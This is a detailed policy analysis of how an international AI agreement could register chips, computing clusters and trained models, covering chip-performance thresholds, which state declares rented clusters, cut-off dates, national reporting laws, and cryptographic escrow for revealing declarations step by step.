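A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform, in trillions per second. The 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately, and the bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. An H100 performs about 494.5 trillion of these steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or 15,824. It performs about twice as many steps per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives nearly the same TPP. The formula excludes the speedup from skipping zeros, which doubles the speed listed in some advertisements.

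Performance formulas go out of date, however. US officials replaced one in 2006 because it had not kept up with computer design and equated cheap commodity machines with specialised high-performance ones, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The first US definition of a controlled AI chip lasted only a year. It considered both a chip's calculating speed and its connection speed, and Nvidia responded with the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but had slower connections. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) then simplified the definition.

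In January 2026 the US government used two measures together to decide which chips it would consider for sale to China case by case. According to the Federal Register (2026), a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the rate at which it moves data in and out of memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X meet both.

A product list is the easiest definition for a customs officer or a data-centre manager to use. But a new chip would stay off the list until the parties agreed to add it, and the state that made it might be slow to agree. A list copied from US export rules would also cover Chinese chips poorly, because those rules exist to control what leaves the United States. The register would have to include Huawei's processors, and the other parties might not accept Huawei's performance figures. They could test a sample of each type of chip, much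 as START inspectors measured one missile of each type before counting the rest.

The best choice is probably a list for known products and a TPP threshold for everything else. The threshold for a single chip can be low if the agreement also sets a minimum size for clusters, since a few slow chips will not reach that minimum. Scher and colleagues rely mainly on the cluster minimum. They add up the capacity of all the chips in a cluster, so a chipmaker gains little by designing a chip to fall just below the single-chip threshold.

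### Difficult cases

Gaming hardware is the hardest to classify. An H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), so the draft's minimum of 16 H100s equals between 48 and 160 gaming PCs. An internet café with 100 machines could be above or below that minimum, depending on its graphics cards. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that developers might one day pool consumer cards for a large training run, and that monitoring such cards would intrude on people's privacy. They expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice a large pool. This favours exempting cards in ordinary PCs but counting them once someone mounts them in racks.

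Older chips should count in proportion to their speed. An A100 counts as 0.315 H100e, so it takes 51 of them to exceed 16 H100e. Leaving older chips out would give states a reason to hoard them.

A finished AI processor combines a logic die, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory in one package. The declaration needs separate entries for unmounted dies and memory stacks, because a state with a packaging plant could later turn them into working processors. Scher and colleagues would monitor the production of both parts from the day their agreement took effect, but their register lists only AI chips in covered clusters. Parts stockpiled before that day could therefore escape both the monitoring and the register.

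The MIRI draft counts broken chips as working ones until officials certify their destruction, and owners may not salvage or resell the parts without permission. If broken chips were exempt, an operator could report a thousand working chips as broken and keep using them. Governments could buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repairs them in secret.

If a chip is in transit between two states on the cut-off date, both might declare it, or neither. The MIRI draft requires 14 days' notice of later transfers and has both states coordinate on custody and receipt, but the first inventory needs its own rule. The simplest rule would be that the sending state declares any chip the buyer has not signed for by the cut-off date. Under the IAEA's INFCIRC/153, the two states similarly agree on the point at which responsibility for nuclear material passes between them, which can be no later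 than the material's arrival.

Military and intelligence agencies will want an exemption for their own computers, some of which have nothing to do with AI. The MIRI draft gives these agencies lighter inspections, with more automated checks and less access for foreigners, but still requires them to declare their clusters. Scher and colleagues admit that unequal treatment could make the agreement look unfair. A full exemption would be worse, since a state could then hide a training cluster on a military base. Scher and Thiergart advise governments to keep AI data centres out of sensitive military sites from the start.

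### What makes a cluster

In the MIRI draft, a covered cluster is any set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, or with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the combined memory of 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers total more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together on a task. Two standard servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit, and adding a third in the same building would make them a covered cluster. Seventeen H100s in one place would count even if they were still in their boxes.

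An earlier version of this definition, in Article II of *If Anyone Builds It*, had no memory limit. Scher and colleagues added one to prevent developers from spreading a forbidden training run across many small groups of chips. In the simplest kind of distributed training, each group holds a full copy of the model, so the group's memory limits the model's size. Common training methods need about 16 bytes per weight, so 1,280 gigabytes is enough for a model of about 80 billion weights.

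The memory limit is often the stricter of the two. The H200 is about as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten of them exceed it. The larger version of the A100 has 80 gigabytes, so 17 of them are covered because of their memory, while it would take 51 to be covered on speed alone.

Any minimum size gives owners a reason to stay just below it. A company with 1,000 H100s could divide them into 63 sets of 16 or fewer and declare nothing. The MIRI draft forbids states from splitting up clusters for this purpose or rotating small sets of chips between sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) instead suggests counting all the chips that one organisation controls, wherever they are. That would catch the company with 63 sites, but not one that had registered each site under a different firm. A treaty could use both approaches.

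### How the minimum follows from the training limit

The right minimum depends on how much training the agreement forbids. The time a cluster needs for a training run is:

time = training FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved)

Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use eight-bit numbers and reach half their top speed. Sixteen H100s would then perform 16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5, or about 1.58 × 10¹⁶, operations a second. They would reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which the draft requires monitoring, in 7.3 days. They would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level above which it bans training. Larger clusters need proportionally less time:

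| Number of H100s | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days | 3.2 years |
| 1,600 | 1.8 hours | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days |

If negotiators consider two years a sufficient obstacle, a ban at 10²⁶ FLOP would let them raise the minimum from 16 H100e to 1,600. Clusters of that size draw over a megawatt, which makes them easier to find, and the register would be shorter. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100e, while 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100e. Most of the sites in the larger group may have no AI chips, but officials would have to rule them out.

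MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the draft uses the lower limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. It acknowledges that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000, and that monitors probably could not reliably find clusters of 16 H100s.

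By the draft's own standard, even a minimum of 16 H100s is too high for one of its rules. The draft bans further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³ FLOP, which 16 H100s would reach in 73 days. Extending that to two years would require a minimum of 1.6 H100e, which would affect individual owners and be nearly impossible to enforce.

Better training methods also weaken any fixed minimum. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years of such progress, 16 H100s could do in 81 days what would have taken them two years at the start. The draft would ban most research into such methods. It also lets the agreement's technical director lower the minimum immediately for 30 days if waiting would be a security risk. After that, the United States and China must both agree to keep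 the change.

Baker and colleagues worry about change in the opposite direction. Consumer hardware may eventually match today's industrial hardware, so a minimum based on the H100 could come to apply to ordinary households. They would cover clusters with the power of thousands of high-end chips, and let the definition of "high-end" change over time. That suits an agreement about the most advanced AI of the day, but it would not suit a permanent ban on systems above a certain level of ability, because the hardware needed to build those systems would become exempt as chips improved.

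### Minimums in other proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that only four set any thresholds. Two of these base the threshold on a cluster's speed. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence for clusters above 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, which is roughly 50 to 100 H100s depending on the number format. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets the figure ten times higher. Both would ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP.

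| Proposal | Smallest cluster covered | Approximate number of H100s | Training ban | Time for such a cluster to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100e | 16 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10¹⁷ FLOP a second | 50–100 | 10²⁷ FLOP | Centuries |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10¹⁸ FLOP a second | 500–1,000 | 10²⁷ FLOP | Decades |
| Baker and colleagues | Thousands of high-end chips | Thousands | None | – |

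The MIRI draft sets the lowest minimum size for declaring a cluster, but it leaves the smallest margin between what can go undeclared and what could break its training ban, because that ban is a thousand times stricter than the other two. Under *A Narrow Path*, a violator would have to combine hundreds of undeclared clusters to break the ban within a year or two.

The last two treaty proposals would also ban clusters above a set speed, 10¹⁹ FLOP a second in *A Narrow Path* and 10²⁰ in *Keep the Future Human*. The higher limit is equivalent to about 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, and some existing data centres exceed it. A baseline declaration would therefore have to include clusters already over the limit, like the Soviet test launchers in START I, and give a date by which their owners must reduce them.

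Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites of about 10,000 H100e if nobody is trying to hide them, but that smaller sites are much harder to detect. By the arithmetic above, 10,000 H100s would take two years to reach the banned amount of compute only if the ban were set at about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An agreement with a lower threshold has to cover smaller clusters, which foreign intelligence may miss. Requiring owners to declare them would still be useful, because most owners obey the law and an inspector who found an undeclared cluster would not have to prove what it was for.

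### Which state declares

Each party to the MIRI draft must declare the clusters "within their jurisdiction". A state's jurisdiction normally covers its territory, but governments also claim authority over their companies abroad. Because AI companies often rent chips in other countries, under this wording two or three states could be responsible for declaring the same cluster, or each could leave it to the others.

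Suppose an American cloud company owns a data centre in Malaysia with 20,000 H100e and rents 12,000 of them to a Chinese developer. If each state must declare the chips on its territory, Malaysia reports all 20,000. This rule is the easiest to check, because Malaysia can order the operator to cooperate and admit inspectors. But if Malaysia has not joined the agreement, nobody declares the chips. If the agreement limits each state's capacity, American companies could also build in Malaysia to keep their chips from counting toward the American limit.

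If the owner's state declares, the United States reports the 20,000, whether or not Malaysia has joined. Governments already apply rules based on who owns a company. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains that US controls on chips for China also cover buyers elsewhere if their headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China. An owner's-state rule would also require finding out who controls each company. The United States would still need Malaysia's consent to send inspectors into the building.

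A rule based on the customer's state would have China report 12,000. That figure is the closest measure of what Chinese developers can train, and without such a rule a state could respect a limit at home while its companies rented whatever they needed elsewhere. But rental contracts can change from week to week, and a customer can rent through an intermediary. China would also have trouble confirming a figure that only the American company could know.

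The best solution is for Malaysia to declare the chips and for the United States to submit a separate list of chips its companies own abroad. If the American list shows 20,000 chips at the site and the Malaysian declaration shows 15,000, inspectors would know to check that site. The Chemical Weapons Convention creates a similar overlap by requiring a state to report another country's chemical weapons on its territory. The data centre's operator would keep customer records for inspectors, and China would remain responsible for reporting any large training run by its developer. Only Malaysia's figure would enter the world total, because adding up all three reports would count 20,000 H100e as 52,000. The treaty would still have to specify whose limit the chips count towards.

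Foreign military bases and Taiwan need special treatment. The state that runs a foreign base should declare any cluster there, because the host government usually cannot inspect the base. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would not accept it as a party in its own right. Scher and colleagues point out that IAEA inspectors already visit Taiwan's nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States, and suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

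### Choosing the cut-off date

The MIRI draft counts a model as existing if developers created it before the agreement took effect. For chips, Article V sets a deadline of 120 days after entry into force for submitting the register, but does not specify the date as of which holdings should be recorded. A state could move chips during those four months and then report its holdings as of whichever day suited it best. The agreement should set a single reference date for all states.

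A cutoff date that has already passed, like START I's, gives nobody a chance to buy or hide chips in response. But inspectors can count only the chips present when they visit, so they would have to reconstruct past holdings from invoices and shipping records. The date would also have to be recent, because the stock of chips is growing so quickly.

A list dated to the day of signature would be more current, but it could be badly out of date by the time inspectors had the right to visit. START I, for example, entered into force more than three years after it was signed. If the cut-off date is the day the agreement takes effect, inspectors can compare the list with what they find soon afterwards. The disadvantage is that everyone can anticipate the date.

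How states act before the cut-off date depends on what they gain or lose by declaring chips. If the agreement gives each state a quota based on its holdings, states will rush to buy. Even without a rush, a state whose stock was tripling each year, as the world's did in 2025, would increase it by 73% in the six months before the cut-off date. A rush would be visible because a few factories make nearly all the chips, but neither side would want to be the first to stop ordering.

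If declaring chips brings only inspections and restrictions, as in the MIRI draft, states have a reason to hide some before the declaration date. Scher and colleagues think there are probably no large secret government AI sites today, but that governments may start building them as they come to see AI as strategically important. They want states to begin tracking each other's larger clusters before the agreement takes effect, and to send staff to the biggest data centres on the first day so that nobody can remove chips.

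A quota also rewards states for declaring too much, just as an exemption for old models tempts developers to declare unfinished ones. States could list broken chips as working, count chips that were still on order or claim a rented cluster that another state had also declared. This incentive could be useful for smuggled chips, because China would have a reason to declare them if each one increased its quota. Under an agreement that offered nothing in return, it would do better to hide them. But the United States might not accept terms that rewarded China for evading its export controls.

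Using two dates would remove much of the incentive to rush to buy chips before an agreement starts. Each state's quota would be based on what it had on a date in the recent past, but it would have to declare everything it had on the day the agreement entered into force. A state with 1 million H100e on the first date and 1.7 million on the second would declare all 1.7 million but could use only 1 million, so buying the extra chips would not raise its quota. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, signed in September 1987, similarly based its limits on each country's production and consumption in 1986.

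The Montreal Protocol also made an exception for certain factories that were already under construction or contract when it was signed. AI companies would ask for the same exception for half-built data centres and chips they had already paid for. This would restart the rush unless the contracts also had to predate the earlier date. But without an exception, the state that had been building fastest would lose the most and might then refuse to sign.

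## Filling in the register and exchanging it without exposing secrets

Once an agreement defines a covered cluster, each state has to find out who on its territory has one. A government can list its own supercomputers from its files, but it may have no current record of the chips companies own.

### Compiling the list

The state first needs a law requiring anyone who owns or operates a covered cluster to report it. Requiring both to report helps because the firm that owns the chips is often not the one that runs the building, so officials can compare two accounts of the same cluster. Scher and colleagues would check these reports against several years of sales records from chipmakers such as Nvidia and Huawei, and from companies such as Dell and Supermicro that build the chips into servers. Customs records show imports, although a customs form may describe an AI server only as a computer.

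A national office then has to reconcile the records. Suppose an operator reports 20,000 chips, but the sellers' records show that it received 20,480. The operator accounts for the difference with return slips for 300 faulty chips and a bill of sale for 180 A100s sold to a university. Those A100s equal 57 H100e, well above the MIRI draft's minimum of 16, so the university should have filed its own report. If it did not, the office has found a missing entry without inspecting a site.

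Sellers' figures can also be in doubt. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Bloomberg in 2026 that the company had counted every chip it shipped to Megaspeed, the cloud company suspected of diverting chips to China. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren disputed this at a hearing in December. A register should therefore record who counted the chips at a site, when and how.

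Owners of small clusters are the most likely to ignore the law or never hear of it. Scher and colleagues suggest paying them to come forward, for example by buying their chips or offering cheap electricity to those who move their chips into a monitored building.

### Reporting duties that exist or have been proposed

The United States came closest to a register of clusters in 2023, when President Biden ordered companies to report any large computing cluster they acquired, built or owned, with its location and total computing power. In January 2024, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to companies that were developing advanced models or planned to, so a cloud company that only rented out chips might not have received one.

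In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months. A company that dropped below the threshold would have to keep filing until it had filed seven reports in a row with nothing new, which would make it harder to leave the register unnoticed. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from companies about the country's industrial base. If the president could use the Act for a baseline declaration, the United States might avoid a delay like the one that made its industrial declaration under the Chemical Weapons Convention three years late.

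The rule never took effect. AGORA, a tracker of AI laws, lists it only as a proposal in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Export rules that might have produced a partial list of foreign clusters were also abandoned. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) describes a now-defunct system of worldwide chip controls with reporting requirements. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). According to a Fudan University analysis based on leaked details, the draft sorted buyers by order size, with the lightest treatment for orders below 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300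 chips.

Most of the data-centre bills in Congress in 2026 are about electricity and water:

- U.S. Congress' *S. 4213* (2026), a Senate bill from March, would require operators to report both.
- The Data Center Oversight Act, which Edwards (2026) describes in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water use*, would also require them to name the owner. The fine for a missing, incomplete or misleading report could reach $1 million a day.
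- A November bill would cover AI data centres above 50 megawatts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). That is enough power for about 70,000 H100e.

The main bills on advanced AI are mostly about models and their developers. According to Hashim and colleagues, one of them, the SAFE AI Act, would let regulators limit the growth of "inputs to the development of frontier models". Those inputs presumably include computing power, so regulators would need to know how much each company had. At the state level, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 apply only to developers, while SB 1047, an earlier California bill that failed, also covered companies that supply computing power.

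The European Union has a register of data centres for its energy policy. Under rules it adopted in 2024, sites with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their owner, location, power capacity and energy use every year. This minimum is enough to power roughly 700 H100e and is much lower than the one in the November bill in Congress. But the reports do not list AI chips, and sites that serve only defence are exempt. In China, officials review the expected energy use of large new projects, and in 2025 the industry ministry published a plan to connect public computing centres and give their capacity standard identifiers. A national office in Brussels or Beijing could use these records to find many of the large buildings, but would still have to ask what is inside them.

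### What one entry contains

The MIRI draft requires each state to list the location of every covered cluster, the type and quantity of its chips, their serial numbers or other identifiers where available, and the connections between them. It does not require states to list the power supply or the owner, but both would be useful. Electricity figures come from a utility with no stake in the chip count, and the owner's name lets officials match the entry with the list of foreign holdings that the owner's government submits.

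An entry for an invented site with 20,000 chips might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Reference date | 30 June, midnight local time | Settles which deliveries count |
| Location | Halls 1 and 2, Eastfield Data Park, with coordinates to the nearest second | Tells inspectors where to go |
| Chip type and quantity | 16,000 Nvidia H100; 4,000 Nvidia A100 | Gives the site's capacity, 17,260 H100e |
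| Serial numbers | A file with 20,000 numbers, sorted by rack and server | Lets inspectors look for a particular chip |
| Interconnect | 400 gigabits a second per H100 and 200 per A100; a line of 100 gigabits a second to the owner's site at Westfield | Shows which chips can work together |
| Power | Grid connection of 30 megawatts; highest use in the past year 24 megawatts | Allows a check against the utility's records |
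| Owner and operator | Company A, whose parent is in another state; Company B runs the building | Links the entry to other states' lists |
| Condition | 19,850 installed, 110 spare, 40 broken | Stops the owner from leaving out broken chips |
| Count | Company B's staff scanned every server on 29 and 30 June | Shows how far to trust the figures |

Some fields help to check others. At full load, the declared chips would use about 13 megawatts, and the other server components, the network and the cooling could use almost as much, so a peak of 24 megawatts is plausible. If the site had declared only 8,000 chips, the same power use would need explaining. Because the line to Westfield exceeds the MIRI draft's limit of 25 gigabits a second, the two sites count as one cluster and their entries should refer to each other.

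Computers can easily handle such a register. The serial numbers of a million chips, at 20 characters each, would fit in a 20-megabyte file.

### The timetable in the MIRI draft

Under Article V of the MIRI draft, each state must submit its register within 120 days of the agreement taking effect and send an updated one at least every 90 days. It must also give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, at home or abroad, and wait for the agreement's technical body to approve the move, which inspectors may watch. If chips have to move in an emergency, the state reports it as soon as it can.

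This is stricter than START I, which let the parties report most changes up to five days after they happened. The advance notices and the monitoring of chip factories would keep the register current between updates. But a large site replaces failed chips constantly, and a two-week wait for each one would be unworkable. The parties would probably need to give standing permission for one-for-one replacements, which the operator could list in the next update.

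The draft's Appendix D has a different timetable that starts with the largest clusters. The last column below shows how long the largest cluster in each group would take to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which the draft bans training.

| Size of cluster | Deadline for registration | Time for the largest to reach the training ban |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10,000 H100e | Day 1 | – |
| 1,000 to 10,000 H100e | Day 10 | 28 hours |
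| 100 to 1,000 H100e | Day 100 | 11.7 days |
| 16 to 100 H100e | Year 2 | 117 days |

The last deadline conflicts with Article V, which gives states 120 days to locate and list every covered cluster, including those of 17 H100e. Under Appendix D, owners should have reported all their clusters by day 100, so the two years may be meant for finding owners who did not report. But a state that discovered a cluster of 50 H100e in its ninth month would meet the deadline in Appendix D and miss the one in Article V. The simplest solution would be to apply the 120-day deadline only to clusters above 100 H100e and give states two years for the rest.

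The staged deadlines also leave time for cheating. In each of the last three groups, the largest clusters could complete at least six forbidden training runs before their deadline. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that staging gives states more opportunity to hide chips, but accept this because most chips are in a few large clusters, which the first two steps would cover within ten days.

### A target list and a commercial secret

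An enemy could use a complete register to pick targets. This fear is reasonable, because Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage of their plan that chips in known places are easier to disable if a state breaks the agreement. Companies also worry that the register could reveal to competitors how much computing power they have, which chips they prefer and how quickly they are expanding.

The locations of the largest sites, those with 10,000 H100e or more, are hardly secret. The register would reveal more about smaller sites, military ones and the equipment inside each building. Serial numbers are especially sensitive for China, because Washington could match them to the makers' sales records and identify the distributors that let smuggled chips through.

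One way to protect secrets is to restrict who sees the register. The Commerce Department promised to treat companies' reports under its 2024 rule as confidential, and the parties to START kept their site diagrams from the public. The MIRI draft requires the technical body to protect commercial and state secrets, but also to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. This would keep a French company's figures from its competitors but not from the two governments, and it would not ease those governments' fears of each other.

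States could also exchange totals first and sites later. Scher and colleagues propose that, before a full agreement, governments voluntarily tell each other how many data centres and large models they have above agreed thresholds. Totals reveal little that would help an attacker. But inspectors can't check a total without a list of sites, and the delay before states exchange those lists gives each one time to find out what the others know and adjust its own list accordingly.

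Scher and Thiergart describe another possibility, in which chips would show their general location by how quickly they respond to signals from servers around the world. An owner who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the responses, however, so this would probably require more secure chips than today's.

### Cryptographic escrow

Cryptographic escrow lets a state commit to a complete list on the first day and reveal it one entry at a time. The US National Academy of Sciences suggested in 2005 that cryptography could help with sensitive nuclear declarations. Glaser and Philippe applied the idea to warheads in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (2017), observing that most states were still reluctant to make baseline declarations. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2018),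 Philippe, Glaser and Felten worked out a scheme for North Korea, which would be unlikely to give the United States a map of its nuclear sites at the start of negotiations.

The scheme uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any data into a short code. Anyone with the data can recompute the code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the data, or find different data with the same code. If a state published a single hash of its whole declaration, it would have to reveal everything at once to prove anything, so Philippe and colleagues instead lay a grid over the country and compute a separate code for each point, whether or not it has a site. They combine the codes in pairs, then combine the results the same way until only one code is left, which the state publishes. For North Korea, a grid with points one minute of latitude and longitude apart has 151,200 points, of which the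 state would probably declare only 100 to 200 as sites.

A country with four grid squares is enough to show how this works. As a toy hash function, take two numbers x and y and keep the last three digits of 31x + 17y. For each square, x is the number of chips in thousands and y is a secret random number:

| Square | Chips (thousands) | Random number | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 412 | 624 |
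| B | 0 | 905 | 385 |
| C | 8 | 267 | 787 |
| D | 0 | 638 | 846 |

The same rule combines the codes for A and B into 889 and those for C and D into 779. Combining 889 and 779 gives 802, which the state publishes. Without the random numbers, a rival could try every plausible number of chips until one matched a square's code.

Months later, inspectors want to visit square C. The state reveals C's chip count (8,000) and random number (267), along with the code for D (846) and the combined code for A and B (889). The inspectors compute C's code, 787, combine it with D's code to get 779, and combine that with the code for A and B to get 802. This matches the published code, so the entry for C was on the original list, and the inspectors have learned nothing about how many chips are in the other squares. If the state had moved 2,000 chips out of C and now claimed that C had always held 6,000, the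 calculation would give 128 instead of 802.

With codes this short, the state could still cheat by giving the random number as 153 instead of 267, because 6,000 chips would then also produce 787. Real hash functions prevent this with much longer codes, typically 256 bits, for which finding such a substitute would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

Philippe and colleagues add two refinements. First, the other side supplies its own random number for each entry, which proves that the state did not prepare the codes before receiving it. Second, each entry can have layers, so that the state first reveals only that a site exists and gives the inventory just before the inspection. An AI register could put a site's address in the outer layer and the serial numbers in the inner one.

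The North Korean scheme assumes a freeze in which nothing moves between sites, but AI chips move constantly. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) handles movement by giving each warhead a chain of codes. Every time a warhead moves or changes status, its owner issues a new code that incorporates the previous one, so nobody can later rewrite the warhead's history without breaking the chain. The system also uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a hidden entry obeys a rule without revealing the entry. In an AI agreement, such proofs might show that a state's hidden entries add up to less than its limit. The project's team showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

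The codes have to remain secure for years. If someone found a way to make two lists with the same code, a state could commit to both and later reveal whichever suited it. Researchers have produced two different PDF files with the same code under an older hash function, SHA-1. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged immediate upgrades to cryptography after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed new weaknesses. The two companies did not name the affected algorithms, so the public does not know whether they include hash functions. Philippe and colleagues recommend combining several hash functions, so that the result is secure as long as one of them is, and issuing new codes if doubts arise. Combining hash functions also helps when governments distrust each other. Perry and Zhukov pair an American standard with a Russian one, and a register for the United States and China could pair an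 American standard with a Chinese one.

A more serious difficulty for AI is that inspectors cannot monitor a site until the state reveals it. North Korea would need months or years to build many more weapons, and satellites could watch for movement in the meantime. But a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could pass the MIRI draft's training limit in 28 hours. Escrow is therefore poorly suited to the addresses of large clusters if an agreement bans training from the first day. It would work better for serial numbers and purchase histories, or for the period before the agreement takes effect, when governments want to commit to a list but are not ready to admit inspectors.

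Escrow also cannot prove that a list is complete. Suppose the country in the example has a secret data centre in square B, which it listed as empty. The published code would still be 802, and every entry the country revealed would match it. A suspicious government could ask about square B, and the country would have to reveal the entry showing zero chips. Only an inspection could show whether that entry was true. If inspectors found chips there, the country could not claim to have declared them, but it could say that they had arrived after the cut-off date. If the country had emptied the building before the inspectors came, the codes would not show that chips had ever been there.

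## Declaring trained models and their weights

A register of clusters cannot show which models existed on the cut-off date, because the same chips could have trained many different models. An agreement that exempts old models therefore needs a separate list of them.

### Which models count as old

In the MIRI draft, the training limit depends on whether a model predates the agreement. Once the agreement takes effect, any further training of an older model counts as post-training, meaning training after the main (pre-training) run, and falls under a limit of 10²³ FLOP instead of 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 existing models were already above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025.

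Developers could gain by passing a new model off as old or an old model off as new. A developer planning to give an old model another 5 × 10²³ FLOP of training would want to pass the result off as a new model, because the limit for new models is ten times higher.

As worded, the draft's cap applies to each training run separately. A developer could train an old model eleven more times, using 9 × 10²² FLOP each time, and add almost 10²⁴ FLOP without exceeding the cap. To prevent this, the parties would need a record of which model each new one was trained from, so that inspectors could add up all the training since the cut-off date. The register in Article V of the draft covers only chips and clusters, so negotiators would have to add one for models.

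### A cut-off date in European law

The European Union's AI Act already sets different deadlines for models depending on when they reached the market. Since 2 August 2025, it has required developers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that were on the EU market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. An amendment in July 2026 postponed several of the Act's other deadlines, but FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that this one did not change. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026.

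The EU AI Act does not create a full inventory of models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally count a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. But developers have to notify the Commission only of models that may pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission must publish a list of those models, according to the text of Article 52(6) reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. Developers of models between the two thresholds keep documentation that officials can request, but don't have to register the models. The Act's definition also excludes models that a company uses only for research or development before release.

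The EU can manage without an inventory because its test is whether a model was on the market, which is usually public knowledge. A mistake also does little harm, since an old model only gets extra time to comply. An agreement that permanently exempted old models would need better evidence, and it would also have to cover models that companies had never released.

The Commission's definition of a model would be a loophole in such an agreement. Under its guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and any later development by the same developer counts as part of the same model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that another company becomes the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, but this threshold never applies to the original developer. A company could therefore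 release a model in July 2025, train it much further and still have until August 2027 to comply. Under the MIRI draft, any further training run above 10²³ FLOP would be a violation.

Some records of older models may already be missing. The Commission does not require developers to retrain models released before August 2025 when information about the training data is no longer available, as long as they disclose and justify the gap. Inspectors checking a baseline would face the same gaps.

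### What a model entry contains

An entry for an invented model, trained at the invented Eastfield site, might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | One code for each version's file, with the file format | Fixes the contents of the weights |
| Training compute | 2.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP for pre-training; 1.5 × 10²⁵ for post-training | Shows which limits apply |
| Dates | Pre-training from 4 November to 20 March; final weights on 12 April | Places the model before the cut-off date |
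| Place of training | Eastfield Data Park | Links the model to the register of clusters |
| Parent model | None; learned partly from the outputs of an earlier model, which has its own entry | Lets inspectors add up training across versions |
| Copies | Eastfield, two rented data centres and one offline backup | Tells inspectors where to look |
| Release | Paid online service since 2 May; weights unpublished | Shows who can use or change the model |
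| Training records | One code for the logs, data list and saved checkpoints | Stops the developer from rewriting them later |

Inspectors can check some of these fields against each other. Eastfield has 17,260 H100e. At 10¹⁵ useful FLOP a second each, they would need 134 days for the pre-training run, which fits the 136 days between the declared dates. If the declared dates were only 60 days apart, either the declared compute would be too high or other chips would have taken part.

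The EU guidelines offer a ready method for the compute field. Developers report the figure to two significant digits, explain how they estimated it and aim to be within 30%. They can work from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their running time and the speed they achieved. For many language models, they can instead work from the model itself:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

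One model in the guidelines has 3.8 billion weights and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), so its training took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. An agreement could require both calculations because they rely on different records.

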